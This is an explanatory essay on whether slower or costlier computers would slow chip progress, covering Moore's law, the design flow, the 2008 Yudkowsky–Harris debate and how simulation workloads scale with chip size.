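# Would slower computers slow chip progress? The feedback loop from design simulation to Moore's law

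## What does it mean to say that computers design their successors?

Engineers design and test computer chips with software that runs on computers built from earlier chips, so progress in chips may help cause further progress. Since 2008, forecasters have disagreed about how much this feedback loop matters, and about whether chip progress would slow if engineers had slower, fewer or more expensive computers.

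### Transistors, nodes and Moore's law

A transistor is an electronic switch, and tens of billions of them can now fit on a piece of silicon about three centimeters across. A chip, or die, is a piece of silicon together with the wiring that joins its transistors into circuits. Each generation of chip manufacturing technology is called a process node and has a name such as 14 nm, N2 or 18A. The names are not measurements. For example, neighboring transistor gates at a "2 nm-class" node are about 48 nanometers apart, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, a Tom's Hardware report on the plans of the Belgian research institute imec.

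In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, projected from a few years of data that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling roughly every year until 1975. In 1975 he revised the period to about two years, as IEEE's *Moore's Law* recounts, and this revised version is now called Moore's law. It is an observed trend, not a law of physics, and it held well for half a century. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* gives an average of 2,308 transistors per microprocessor in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

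Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, not the speed of a processor or its price. Speed is easy to confuse with transistor count because the two rose together for decades. Each generation doubled the transistors and raised the clock rate (the number of steps a processor takes per second) by about 40%, an engineer at the processor company Codasip recalls in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*. Clock rates stopped rising around 2005 because of heat. Transistor counts kept rising, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processor cores on one chip.

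How fast transistor counts are growing today depends on whether one measures them per package or per die. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, put 80 billion transistors on its 2022 Hopper processor, according to Tirumala and Wong (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*. Nvidia says its Rubin processor, announced in January 2026, has 336 billion. That is 4.2 times as many in about four years, or a doubling every 1.9 years, in line with Moore's law. But Rubin has two dies in one package, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, while Hopper has a single die of that size. Per die, the count doubled every 3.7 years.

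Two products from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but manufacturers' figures support it and suggest that the next gains in density will be smaller. New nodes now arrive about every three years instead of every two. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began mass production at its N2 node in late 2025. According to SemiAnalysis, N2's density (transistors per unit of area) is a little more than 1.15 times that of the previous node. For A14, the node it plans for 2028, TSMC (2025) announced a gain in logic density of more than 20%. At 20% every three years, density would take about eleven years to double. On-chip memory is improving even more slowly than logic. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective by a forecaster who had been optimistic about scaling in 2021, notes that the memory cell in one version of TSMC's 3 nm technology was no smaller than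 in its 5 nm technology. So the largest products are keeping to Moore's law, but increasingly by using more silicon.

### From specification to working silicon

A leading processor takes years to design. Intel's Pentium 4, with 42 million transistors, occupied hundreds of engineers for five years, according to a 2005 study by Brown and Linden that the essayist Gwern, in *Slowing Moore's Law*, quotes at length. Simple chips go faster: Greaves, in *ASIC Design Flow Diagram*, a page of Cambridge course notes, suggests that the path from first design entry to fabrication might take six months. The order of the work is much the same in both cases. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide it into thirteen stages, which overlap and often send engineers back to an earlier one. (EDA, electronic design automation, is the industry's name for the software used to design, simulate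 and check chips.)

The work begins with a specification of what the chip is for, how fast it should be, and the limits on its power, area and cost. Architects then choose the main blocks and how they connect. Even at this stage they use computers, simulating the performance of many arrangements with different memory sizes and connection widths before they settle on one.

The next step is logic design, in which engineers write code in a hardware description language to specify what every part of the circuit does at each tick of the clock. In most large chips, only 20 to 30% of this code is new, and the company licenses the rest as finished blocks. Writing the code is mostly human work, and the automatic checks for coding mistakes are quick.

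The heavy computing starts with verification, which is checking before manufacture that the design does what it should. Engineers simulate the design on enormous numbers of test cases, and for some properties they use software that searches for a mathematical proof. Wong and colleagues put verification at up to 70% of a project's total effort. Much of that effort is people writing tests and finding the causes of failures, so the figure does not measure how long anyone waits for a computer.

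Once the logic is stable, software translates it into a network of elementary circuits, places each one on the die, and routes the wires between them. This process, called layout, is also a large computation. If a signal would arrive too late, engineers rework its path. After a last round of checks comes tapeout, when the team prepares the finished layout for making the masks, the stencils that print the chip. More computing follows, to distort the mask patterns so that the right shapes appear on the silicon. The factory then makes the first wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips. This involves thousands of physical steps and takes three to four months, which faster design computers do not shorten.

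Finally, the engineers test the real chips, and the first version rarely goes on sale. Each correction requires at least some new masks and another pass through the factory, which takes a few months. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* reports that Intel's Ice Lake processor went through six such revisions, and that its successor, Sapphire Rapids, had by then reached twelve and still wasn't ready for volume sale. These revisions are the best reason to think that simulation affects how long a chip takes to develop, because engineers can fix a bug found before tapeout by changing the code, while the same bug found in silicon can add three months.

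### Designing a chip and developing a node

Everything above assumes a working process node. Developing one is a separate activity, often done by a separate company. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories, while TSMC develops nodes and manufactures other companies' designs. Process development takes longer than chip design. Imec's current roadmap extends to 2038 and includes stacked transistors, which Imec expects to become a candidate for production around 2033. Imec's researchers also use simulation, chiefly of the physics of transistors and manufacturing steps, but they must also build test structures and learn from what fails.

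The feedback loop could be strong in chip design and weak in process development, or the reverse. Moore's law, as a count of transistors on actual products, depends on both activities. A shorter design cycle brings a product to market sooner but doesn't make its transistors smaller. A reader commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky 2008), the essay that began much of the argument, wrote that the bottleneck was getting circuits to work reliably at the new node, and that a company that managed it could probably gain speed by reusing its old design. But a reused design has the same number of transistors as before. Before a company can make a chip with 336 billion transistors, someone has to design and check it.

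### The loop, step by step

Better chips provide more computing power per dollar, which lets engineers run more simulations or more detailed ones. Better simulations help them design better chips, or finish the same chips sooner. Those chips go into the computers engineers use next, and the cycle repeats. Each step depends on an assumption.

Better chips make computing cheaper only if the gain reaches buyers and suits their work. With AI chips, the gain has reached buyers lately. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. But this is peak performance on the kind of arithmetic that AI systems use, and Epoch warns that the gain on any particular workload can be quite different. Much logic simulation still runs on general-purpose processors, so the gain for chipmakers may well be smaller.

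More computing power leads to more simulation only if engineers buy the new machines and their software can use them. The next chip is also harder to simulate than the last. *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simple version of this relation, in which each generation of computers needs twice the computing power of the last to design in a given amount of time. If that is right, doubling compute only keeps the design cycle from getting longer. The loop would then be helping to sustain the pace of progress, and the sign of its importance would be a slowdown when compute stopped growing.

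The last step, from simulation to better or earlier chips, depends on simulation having held the project back, which is sometimes the case. Wong and colleagues report that companies' own verification servers are now usually insufficient, and that teams rent extra machines from cloud providers in the rush before tapeout. They also report that the industry cannot hire verification engineers fast enough, and that for the largest current designs, neither more engineers nor more servers would be enough alone. A project that is short of people or waiting for wafers gains little from a faster simulator.

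### Strong and weak

Engineers clearly use computers to design computers, but the important question is how much the pace of progress would change if the computers changed. Yudkowsky's essay offers a way to define this, using the example of someone with a steady salary who unexpectedly receives $10,000. If they habitually invest half of any money they find, their future earnings rise noticeably. If they buy one $100 bond a year whatever happens, the windfall makes no lasting difference. If they invest 0.1% of everything they receive, their earnings do feed back into further earnings, but so weakly that other influences would outweigh the effect.

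The same test for chips is to change how much compute engineers have, hold their knowledge fixed, and see how much the pace of chip progress changes. Yudkowsky posed this as a thought experiment about Intel. Knowledge is held fixed to isolate what the computers contribute, since better computers normally arrive together with a better understanding of how to make them. Suppose a new generation takes 24 months and engineers permanently lose half their compute. The loop is strong if the next generation takes 48 months, because the pace has then fallen in proportion to compute, and weak if it takes 25 months.

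The strength of this feedback can be measured by the elasticity of pace with respect to compute, which is roughly the percentage by which the pace changes when compute changes by 1%. In the 48-month case the elasticity is 1, and in the 25-month case it is about 0.06. The elasticity may also differ depending on whether compute is added or removed, since taking away machines that a team relies on could slow its work more than extra machines would speed it up.

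A loop can also be weak by this definition even when computers are indispensable. Wong and colleagues write that no chip designed since the mid-1980s would exist without design software. This is surely close to the truth, since nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. But proof that progress would stop without any computers is very little evidence of what would happen if we lost half of them, which is much closer to the effect of a slowdown in computing.

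### Three ways for computing to slow down

"Slower computers" could mean that single processors stop getting faster, that compute stops getting cheaper, or that chips are in short supply. Engineers would work around each problem differently, so evidence about one applies only partly to the others.

When single processors stop getting faster, as happened around 2005, a design team can still buy more of them. The extra processors speed up work that divides into independent pieces, such as thousands of separate test cases, but not a long computation in which every step depends on the one before.

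If compute stops getting cheaper, designers can still use all the same machines, but their bill will grow in proportion to the amount of computation they do. This may be less remote than Epoch's figures suggest. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* includes an analyst's estimate that the cost per transistor was flat for years and is now rising at TSMC's N2 node. That estimate is compatible with Epoch's figures, because the price of compute also depends on how much calculation designers get out of each transistor and on the seller's margin. But if transistors no longer get cheaper, one of the things that used to make compute cheaper is gone.

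In a shortage, buyers cannot get the machines or must wait for them. Gwern argues that the chip industry is unusually vulnerable to shortages because fewer than fourteen companies do most of the world's chip manufacturing, and only a handful can work at the most advanced nodes. War or regulation could cut supply quickly, and a missing component can do so on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that advanced packaging and a special type of memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of logic dies was adequate. Manufacturers do respond by expanding, but factories take years to build. TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026), for example, reports that TSMC planned to start raising production at five 2 nm factories in 2026. Chipmakers would keep running the computers they already own, so in a shortage their compute would stop growing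 well before it began to shrink.

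## Who has argued that the loop is strong, and who that it is weak?

The argument began as a side issue in a debate about artificial intelligence. In late 2008, the economist Hanson and the AI theorist Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, were debating whether an AI that could redesign itself would improve explosively. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, thought this kind of self-improvement was not new, since engineers had long used computers to design better computers. A comment in the same discussion traced the idea to a 1991 lecture in which the biologist Richard Dawkins called it "self-feeding co-evolution". Yudkowsky answered Tyler on December 5, 2008 with an essay arguing that the loop exists but is weak. A former Intel employee disagreed in the comments, and much of the later argument stems from that exchange.

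### The windfall test

*Sustained Strong Recursion* leads up to its test of an unexpected $10,000 by comparing ways that money grows. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond paying $500 a year has, strictly speaking, used earnings to raise earnings. But their total earnings after t years rise only from 100,000t to 100,500t dollars, a slightly steeper straight line. If they instead hold $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvest 80% of the interest, their holding grows by 4% a year, along the exponential curve 100,000e^(0.04t).

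The exponential shape of Moore's law is poor evidence for the loop, because steady percentage growth from any cause produces the same curve. So Yudkowsky applied the windfall test to Intel's computers.

If Intel's engineers in 2008 could have used only computers from 1998, how much later would the next generation of chips have arrived? If they had instead received computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could run the machines but not learn how they were made, how much sooner would it have arrived? Yudkowsky was using "Moore's law" loosely, for the whole family of exponential trends in computing. He took the normal doubling time to be 18 months, which means that ten years of progress multiplies compute by about 100.

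He guessed that "not all that much happens". A doubling might take 19 months with the old computers and 17 months with the future ones. He thought two more dramatic answers were very wrong. One was that engineers with 1998 computers would add only as many transistors per year as they had in 1998. The other was that engineers with 2018 computers would double their results every 1.8 months until they had caught up with 2018.

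Yudkowsky's reason was that, as far as he knew, neither the speed of single processors nor the price of compute limited Intel's research. He supposed that the company spent little on computing clusters compared with salaries and factories. He had never worked at Intel, and he invited correction from anyone who had.

A commenter called GenericThinker, who claimed to have designed chips, objected that 1998 computers could not simulate newer chips. By the time of the comment, Intel had built a research chip that could perform about a trillion calculations per second, roughly what GenericThinker remembered as the best performance of any computer in 1998. Simulating a chip takes more computing than the chip itself provides, so on this argument the engineers would have needed more than the best computer of 1998. This overstates the difficulty, because a simulation can run much more slowly than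 the real chip and still find errors. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines into a cluster. It would spend more on computers, but he expected the bill to remain an insignificant fraction of the company's income.

That last step depends on how little Intel was spending on design computing to begin with. If it was spending 1% of its budget (an invented figure), the same calculations on 1998 machines at 1998 prices would have cost about 100 times as much, which is the entire budget. Either the true share was far below 1%, or the engineers would have had to manage with much less calculation. Yudkowsky also made an exception, which turned out to matter, for simulating the physics of new chip technologies. He thought that might be a problem, though he expected no trouble with simulating a chip's logic.

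### A former Intel employee's answer

Jed Harris, whom Hanson later called a "chip expert", had worked at Intel, including two years running an AI lab in process engineering. In his comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he wrote that more compute leads to faster progress, that the relation is probably close to linear, and that "the multiplier is not small".

The first was timing. A signal needs time to pass through a chain of circuits, and the slowest chains, called critical paths, limit how fast the whole chip can run. Engineers find these paths, and check their repairs, with physically realistic simulations. The better the simulation, the smaller the margin for error they have to leave. According to Harris, the available compute usually limited the quality of the simulation, though sometimes the limit was how well the engineers understood the physics. This is good evidence that compute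 improves chips, but the improvement here is in clock speed, so the example bears on Moore's law only in the loose sense in which Yudkowsky was using the term.

The other example came from manufacturing. A man who later worked for Harris had found a way to watch a chip operate under a scanning electron microscope, by using the way the chip's electric charges disturb the microscope's beam. He had to write software to coordinate the scanning, the imaging and the chip itself, and he wrote much of it in Lisp, a programming language that suits quick experiments. With this tool he traced some serious manufacturing problems that nobody else could diagnose. Harris concluded that progress often depends on how quickly people can try out new software tools, and that plentiful compute lets them use programs that run inefficiently but are easy to change.

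The microscope story shows that computers can speed up process development without simulating anything, so looking only at simulation would miss some of their effect. The size of that effect is hard to estimate from the story, because the man needed a clever idea as well as a computer, and nothing in the account shows how much longer he would have taken with a machine half as fast.

Yudkowsky asked Harris for a rough estimate of the effect on Moore's law. Harris first objected that a permanent stock of 1998 computers would become a worse handicap every year as chips grew more complex. He preferred to imagine a company whose computers were always ten years behind or ahead. He was "moderately sure" that, with the same designers and the same tolerance for bugs, the length of a design cycle would scale closely with compute, and that cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from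 ten years ahead. He added that this roughly fitted the record, since cycles had kept about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex.

Harris's estimate covers only design. Taken alone, it is about as far from Yudkowsky's guess as an estimate can be. Harris thought more compute would probably speed up process development too, but he had never been a process designer, and he knew the work needed many physical experiments that computers could not speed up. So he assumed, "very conservatively" in his words, that compute had no effect on process development.

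With that assumption, the two men nearly agree on how faster computers would affect transistor counts. The manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, so future computers would not raise that number. Intel could redesign much the same chip hundreds of times as often, but Harris saw little economic sense in that. He expected the company to use the extra experiments to try more radical designs that would make better use of the same number of transistors: chips without a central clock, chips that work with values other than 0 and 1, or chips that keep far more of their circuits busy at once. He wrote that only about a tenth of the devices on a chip changed state at any tick of the clock.

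The two sides do disagree about what would happen if compute were taken away. Harris thought that a company with hundreds of times less compute would have to be extremely conservative, staying well clear of possible timing errors, and that its new designs would appear much more slowly. Even if process development continued on schedule, the new factories might sit idle until designs were ready. This is a reason to expect removing compute to matter more than adding it. If process development is the slower of the two activities, speeding up design gains little, but slowing design down enough would make it the bottleneck.

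Harris also suggested that a company short of compute would probably have moved to multiple cores much sooner, because designing ever larger single processors would have become intractable. Copying a simple core or adding memory increases the transistor count with comparatively little design work. A shortage of design computing could therefore hurt chips' performance much more than their transistor counts.

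### Can more computers replace faster ones?

Yudkowsky had relied on clusters in his answer to GenericThinker. Harris rejected this, writing that Intel could not in general use more processors in place of faster ones, because software that runs much faster on many processors is hard to write and even harder to change afterwards. Few people could do this work, he added, and Intel could not easily find more.

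In the same discussion, Yudkowsky thanked Harris and admitted that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on physics simulation. He pointed out that single processors had already stopped getting faster, so if Intel depended on their speed, Moore's law should slow down within five or ten years. He asked whether Harris would predict that.

Harris expected a slowdown only in chip improvements that required major new methods of simulation, or designs that broke the assumptions built into existing simulators. He thought such improvements were rare and could not list any past examples. Programmers had learned to make fairly structured computations run dozens of times faster on dozens of cores, he wrote, and speedups in the hundreds were possible in many cases. He thought Intel could "probably maintain most of its computational curve-riding".

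With this, he withdrew much of his objection to clusters. Another commenter objected that parallel software would have to improve at just the right rate for Harris to be correct. If it improved too slowly, Moore's law should falter, and if it improved quickly, Intel should be able to get ahead of the trend by spending more money. The years after 2005, when clock rates stopped rising, provide a natural test of this.

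### Factories, other people's computers and customers

Several participants thought that compute inside Intel was the wrong thing to look at. Phil Goetz, a reader, placed the bottleneck in the factory, in getting circuits to work reliably at a new node. He suggested that a company could then shrink its old design. Harris replied that the physics changes with size, so the critical paths in a smaller version move in ways that engineers cannot entirely predict, and they have to simulate the design again. A shrink therefore needs computing, but Goetz's main point still holds, because engineers can run these simulations while others are still getting the node to work. The simulations delay the product only if they finish after the node is working.

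Tyler made a broader objection. He said that the line Yudkowsky had attributed to him was not his own, but he defended the position anyway. He conceded that Intel's chips have "only minor direct effects on productivity within Intel", but argued that they also help the people who write Intel's software tools, design the other parts of its computers, and put useful information on the internet. He described Intel's processors as one organ in a civilization that improves itself, and thought Yudkowsky's test was "the wrong sum" because it changed only one company's computers.

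Tyler had a point that if compute stopped improving, software companies, equipment makers and universities would be affected along with Intel, so an experiment confined to Intel's engineers must leave something out. But his larger claim is much harder to test. He gave no estimate of the indirect effects and no way to make one. His main evidence was that technology advances steadily, which is equally compatible with a weak loop and a growing number of engineers. Another commenter raised that possibility, asking how much of Moore's law came from the growing number of researchers the industry had drawn in over fifty years.

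Yudkowsky asked whether much more or much less compute would change Intel's progress tremendously or have only "small fractional effects". Hanson objected that he could not see where one ended and the other began. Measuring the loop as an elasticity avoids this problem. Days later, Hanson still treated the question as open in a post reprinted in the book edition of his debate with Yudkowsky. He noted that Yudkowsky called it a myth that chip developers need the latest chips to keep up their pace, and that Harris seemed to disagree.

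Yudkowsky recognized that if the loop was weak, something else had to explain why progress had been exponential. He suggested that customers respond to ratios. If going from 100 to 200 units of compute is worth as much to them as going from 1 to 2 once was, Intel would aim for the same percentage improvement in each generation and raise its research spending only as far as that required. On this view, progress is exponential because companies aim for exponential progress. A company that lost some of its compute would try to maintain the pace by using more money or people, for as long as it could afford to.

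### Why had Intel not bought more?

The question came up again in 2012, in the comments on Holden Karnofsky's essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organization where Yudkowsky worked. One commenter cited Harris as evidence that each generation of hardware needs long simulations on the previous one, however clever the engineers are, and a critic replied with a dilemma.

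The critic doubted that computer speed was a bottleneck, whether or not engineers can divide a simulation among many machines. If a simulation is one long chain of dependent steps, extra machines cannot shorten it, and Moore's law should have faltered when clock rates stopped rising, but it had not. If engineers can divide the simulation, Intel could have bought more machines and moved ahead of Moore's law. A true bottleneck would also have led to very heavy spending on computers, and the critic doubted that Intel spent so much. Nor did the critic believe that parallel software had improved at exactly the rate needed to make up for the stalled clocks. If such software was so valuable, the critic asked, why had Intel not hired all the experts in it, and why had it not started twenty years earlier?

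Harris's defender saw no coincidence to explain, calling Moore's law "a shared business plan of the industry". By this account, companies planned their chips years in advance, so they were not surprised when clock rates stopped rising. Designers turned to parallel hardware, and programmers followed only when they had to, because until then processors had kept getting faster anyway.

The critic focused on the word "unnecessary", arguing that if Intel could have run its simulations in parallel in the 1990s but did not need to, it could have beaten the schedule and chose not to. Moore's law would then be a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which companies hit the target because they all plan to hit it. The critic concluded that there was no bottleneck.

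The defender answered that one large distributed computer is often a waste of money compared with a workstation for each engineer, and that companies had sped up their simulations by the right amount to keep down both the cost and the risk of missing the schedule. If an engineer spends, say, 30% of the time waiting for simulations, removing the wait entirely can save no more than that 30%, which limits what the company should pay to remove it. In a year or two the company could also buy equipment that was twice as fast, which it would have to do anyway to keep up. As evidence that the waiting mattered, the defender pointed out that Nvidia was buying expensive emulators, machines built to imitate chip designs, from the company Cadence.

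This answers the critic's question, because a company can leave its engineers waiting for computers and still be right not to buy more. But the 30% was only an illustration, and neither participant knew how long engineers at Intel waited.

The critic's conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. A company that buys just enough compute each year to meet a target has no bottleneck in the sense that it could buy more. But it may still depend heavily on compute getting cheaper, because each generation of chips takes more calculation to design. If the price stopped falling, the same target would cost more with every generation, and the company would eventually have to relax it. A shared plan can explain why progress was so regular, but agreeing on a plan doesn't make it feasible. The industry wanted to keep raising clock rates, for example, but heat prevented it.

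### Progress as a function of engineers

Yudkowsky (2013) returned to Moore's law in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report on self-improving AI. He conceded in a footnote that engineers could no longer design a leading processor, which by then had more than two billion transistors, without computers. He also listed chip-design programs among the things engineers had invented to make progress, along with physical theories, experiments and better tools. GenericThinker had insisted on much the same thing in 2008. But the loop can be weak even if computers are indispensable, so the concession is compatible with Yudkowsky's original guess.

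The report's main argument about chips is directed at people who treat Moore's law as a fact about the calendar. Yudkowsky recalled asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in 2001, why his graph of computing power followed the same trend even after machines had become far more intelligent than people. Kurzweil replied that such machines would provide what the trend needed in order to continue. Yudkowsky thought this put cause and effect the wrong way round. In his picture each generation of chips is more difficult to make than the last, and engineers overcome the difficulty by thinking, experimenting and building tools. The rate of progress should therefore be "a function of the engineers", and faster engineers should produce faster progress. (He was leading up to the case of researchers who themselves run on chips, where the loop would obviously be strong.)

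He offered some evidence that Intel's researcher-hours and inflation-adjusted spending had both grown exponentially, though more slowly than computing power. The growing investment supports the view that people and money sustained Moore's law. But the faster growth in computing power is also consistent with the loop, because better computers may have made each hour of research more productive.

Tyler took this line when he read the report. He objected that engineers' brains may have stayed the same for a century, but their machines, software and culture had not. The familiar rate of Moore's law was achieved by engineers whose tools improved every year, so it already includes the contribution of better computers. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to infer the strength of the loop from the historical curve. Researchers, budgets and compute all grew together for decades, so nobody, including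 Tyler, can estimate from the curve alone how much each of them contributed.

In another footnote, Yudkowsky suggested that the industry's expectations might have been a self-fulfilling target. Intel might have adjusted its research spending to match them, producing a smooth trend even where the technical difficulty rose unevenly. He thought this could be tested in principle, since people at Intel must have made such decisions, but he knew of no accessible data that would settle it.

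One participant in the discussion of the report suggested checking whether people or equipment limit research by asking whether laboratories run all night, with researchers sometimes idle while they wait for results. Several scientists replied that their laboratories did. One had started a program each afternoon while writing a thesis and collected the results the next morning. Tyler thought the check revealed little about how much computers contribute. He was right about their total contribution, but it is nearly the right question to ask about the effect of somewhat slower computers. However, the people who answered came from academic research, including particle physics, and not from chip companies.

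### The facts that would decide it

The participants argued mostly from general principles because they lacked a handful of facts about chip companies. These are the ones on which the answer depends:

- How much of a design cycle engineers spend waiting for computers and nothing else. For cycle length to scale closely with compute, as Harris claimed, this must be nearly all of it. For Yudkowsky's guess to hold without extra spending, it must be very little.
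- Whether the large simulations can run on many machines at once, so that a company can make up for slow processors with money.
- What chipmakers spend on design computing, compared with salaries and factories, and how fast the amount of calculation per chip is growing. A small bill makes it easy to replace lost compute, but only for a while if the price of compute has stopped falling and the work keeps growing.
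- Whether new process nodes arrive when simulations finish or when physical experiments succeed. Harris set this question aside with his cautious assumption, and for transistor counts it may matter more than everything he knew about design.
- Whether a team that finished early would release its chip early. If companies hold finished designs back until a planned date, or until the factory is ready, then some loss of compute would use up slack and delay nothing.

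We need more than one of these to reach a verdict. Suppose that engineers wait a great deal while their employer spends little on computers. The waiting would seem to support Harris, and the low spending Yudkowsky. The 2012 account of cost and schedule risk would explain both, because on that account the company could avoid much of the waiting by spending more but has decided that the time saved is not worth the money.

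## What does simulation do in chip design, and how fast does the work grow?

Harris and Yudkowsky argued mostly about "simulation", but chip designers run several different kinds of computation. For some, the amount of work grows much faster than the size of the chip. Some can be split across ten thousand machines, while others barely benefit from a second. A shortage of compute would therefore hurt some parts of a project long before others.

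### Logic simulation

Logic simulation runs a test, such as a short program, on the code that describes a chip. It computes the values of the chip's signals at each clock tick, and engineers compare the results with what the chip should have done. For a processor, they can get the expected results from a simpler model that is known to execute instructions correctly. *DiffTest-H* (2025), an open-source tool, compares the simulated processor with such a model instruction by instruction.

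*GSIM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method. The simulator turns the design into a graph whose nodes are pieces of logic and registers (small stores that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next) and whose edges are the connections between them. It orders the nodes so that each comes after those it depends on, then computes all of them once per clock cycle. The work per cycle is therefore roughly proportional to the number of nodes. Most of a circuit is idle at any moment. In XiangShan, a recent open-source processor, only about 4.6% of the nodes were active in an average cycle of one test program. A more sophisticated simulator can skip the idle nodes, but it has to check which ones to skip, and the checking also grows with the design.

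To show how design size affects simulation speed, Chen and colleagues booted Linux on four simulated processors, using the free simulator Verilator on a desktop computer. A processor designed by an undergraduate, with about 9,900 nodes, ran at about 900,000 cycles per second. XiangShan, which is 626 times as large with 6.2 million nodes, ran 1,000 times slower, at about 900 cycles per second.

Part of the extra slowdown probably comes from memory. The simulator of a large design is a program too big for the processor's fastest memory, and the computer has to run through much of it for every simulated cycle, so the processor often has to wait for instructions to arrive from slower memory. In an experiment in *RTeAAL Sim* (2026), the rate at which the processor stalled while fetching instructions rose from 48% to 81% as the simulated design grew from 1 core to 24.

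This is only the work of simulating a single cycle. A larger chip also needs more cycles of testing, because it has more features and more ways for them to interfere with each other. If doubling the transistors doubled both the work per cycle and the number of cycles, the total work would quadruple. The number of cycles is much harder to estimate than the work per cycle, because it depends on how sure the engineers want to be.

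Separate tests can run on separate machines. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues, 2009) reported that Intel ran more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for each design, for several quarters in a row.

A single long test is harder to speed up by adding processors, as *Parendi* (Emami, Bourgeat and Larus, 2024) explains. In every simulated cycle, each processor computes its part of the chip, sends its results to the others, and waits for them all to finish. Adding processors shortens the computing but tends to lengthen the sending and waiting. A cycle also can't take less time than its slowest indivisible piece, however many processors are used. On an ordinary server, a simulation of a small processor core ran at 220,000 cycles per second on one thread (one stream of instructions) and at 99,000 on two.

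Large designs gain only a little more from parallel simulation. Chen and colleagues' averages for XiangShan imply that Verilator ran about three times as fast on eight threads as on one. Emami and colleagues used up to 5,888 small cores on a machine built for AI, and their simulations ran 2.8 times faster on average than Verilator did on large servers. They estimate that simulating current chips as fast as engineers simulated the chips of 2006 would require dividing each simulation among hundreds or thousands of cores.

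So Harris was largely right that more processors can't replace faster ones when the test is one long run in software, and Yudkowsky was right about the 100,000 weekly jobs.

### Emulation

For long runs, such as booting an operating system and testing its drivers, companies buy emulators. An emulator takes the same code as a logic simulator, but software translates the code into a configuration for special hardware, which may be custom processors or FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure). Engineers get the same kind of results much sooner. Chen and colleagues rate FPGA prototypes as the fastest option, but with limited debugging tools. Emulators are also fast and are easier to debug, but are "extremely expensive". Software simulation is slow but cheap, and it lets engineers see every signal.

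Converge Digest's *Cadence and NVIDIA Break Power Analysis Limits for Billion-Gate AI Chips* (2025) reports that Cadence's Palladium Z3 emulator can analyze the power use of a billion-gate AI design over "billions of cycles" in two to three hours. (A gate is an elementary logic circuit made of a few transistors.) Two billion cycles in three hours would be about 185,000 per second, or 200 times the speed of XiangShan in Verilator, for a much larger design.

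An emulator must hold the whole design, so the amount of hardware it needs grows in proportion to the chip, but its speed need not fall. Intel's slides on the original Pentium, a 1993 processor with 3.1 million transistors, put emulation at hundreds of thousands of cycles per second. Three decades later, Cadence says its Palladium Z3 emulator and a companion FPGA system played a key role in verifying Nvidia's Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors. Emulation speed is still of the same order.

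Emulation therefore answers part of Harris's objection to clusters, because a company with enough money can spread one long run over a lot of hardware. But emulation also depends on chip progress, because emulators contain chips. If chips stopped improving, each larger design would need a proportionally larger emulator.

According to Design & Reuse, Nvidia has the largest installation of Palladium machines, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Blackwell would not exist without them. Engineers already share these machines. Even the small model described in Cadence's *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* (2026), which has a capacity of 128 million gates, serves up to eight users at once. With half as many machines, engineers would wait longer to use them.

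### Formal verification

Formal verification software takes a design and a precise statement that should always be true of it, such as that a multiplier rounds correctly. It returns a proof or a counterexample, unless it runs out of time or memory first. Each additional bit of storage doubles the number of states the circuit might be in. Good algorithms avoid visiting the states one by one, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of bits. Different statements can be checked on different machines, but a single hard proof is difficult to divide among them.

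Engineers therefore apply the method to selected parts of a chip. Bentley writes in *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* that proving the whole design correct was far beyond the tools of the time. His team at Intel concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and instruction decoding, where bugs had previously reached finished chips. The team produced more than 10,000 proofs and found over 100 bugs. He thought about 20 of these would have escaped every other check before manufacture.

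An easier variant checks that the network of gates still does the same thing as the original code. It works on very large designs because the software can usually match small pieces of the network with small pieces of the code.

### Circuits, timing and layout

While logic simulation treats a signal as a 0 or a 1, circuit-level simulation computes actual voltages and currents. It takes a list of transistors and wires, with a physical model of each, and produces curves over time. At each small time step, the software solves a system of equations with at least one unknown for each junction in the circuit. The work per step usually grows somewhat faster than the circuit, and a step can't begin until the previous one has finished.

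Engineers simulate memory cells, analog circuits and the library of standard gates this way, but not whole processors. Software assembles the rest of the chip from the standard gates. Engineers repeat each simulation for many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation, and the repetitions can all run at once. A chip with twice as many transistors doesn't need twice as many types of gate, so this work depends more on how complicated the process node is than on the size of the chip.

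Timing analysis uses the results. It takes the network of gates, the delay of each gate and an estimated delay for each wire, and calculates how much time every signal has to spare before the next clock tick. The software goes through the network once, recording the latest time at which a signal could reach each gate, instead of listing the enormous number of possible paths. The work is therefore roughly proportional to the number of gates and wires. Engineers repeat the analysis for many operating conditions, again on separate machines.

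Placement gives each gate in the network a position, and routing gives each wire a path. Ten gates can go into ten positions in 3.6 million ways, and a block of a real chip may have millions of gates, so no program can try every arrangement. The software instead starts with a rough arrangement and improves it in steps, which keeps the growth in running time closer to proportional than to exponential. The steps depend on one another. Engineers can still divide the chip into blocks and lay them out in parallel, but the result is worse where the blocks meet. Timing analysis then finds signals that arrive too late, and the layout has to change again.

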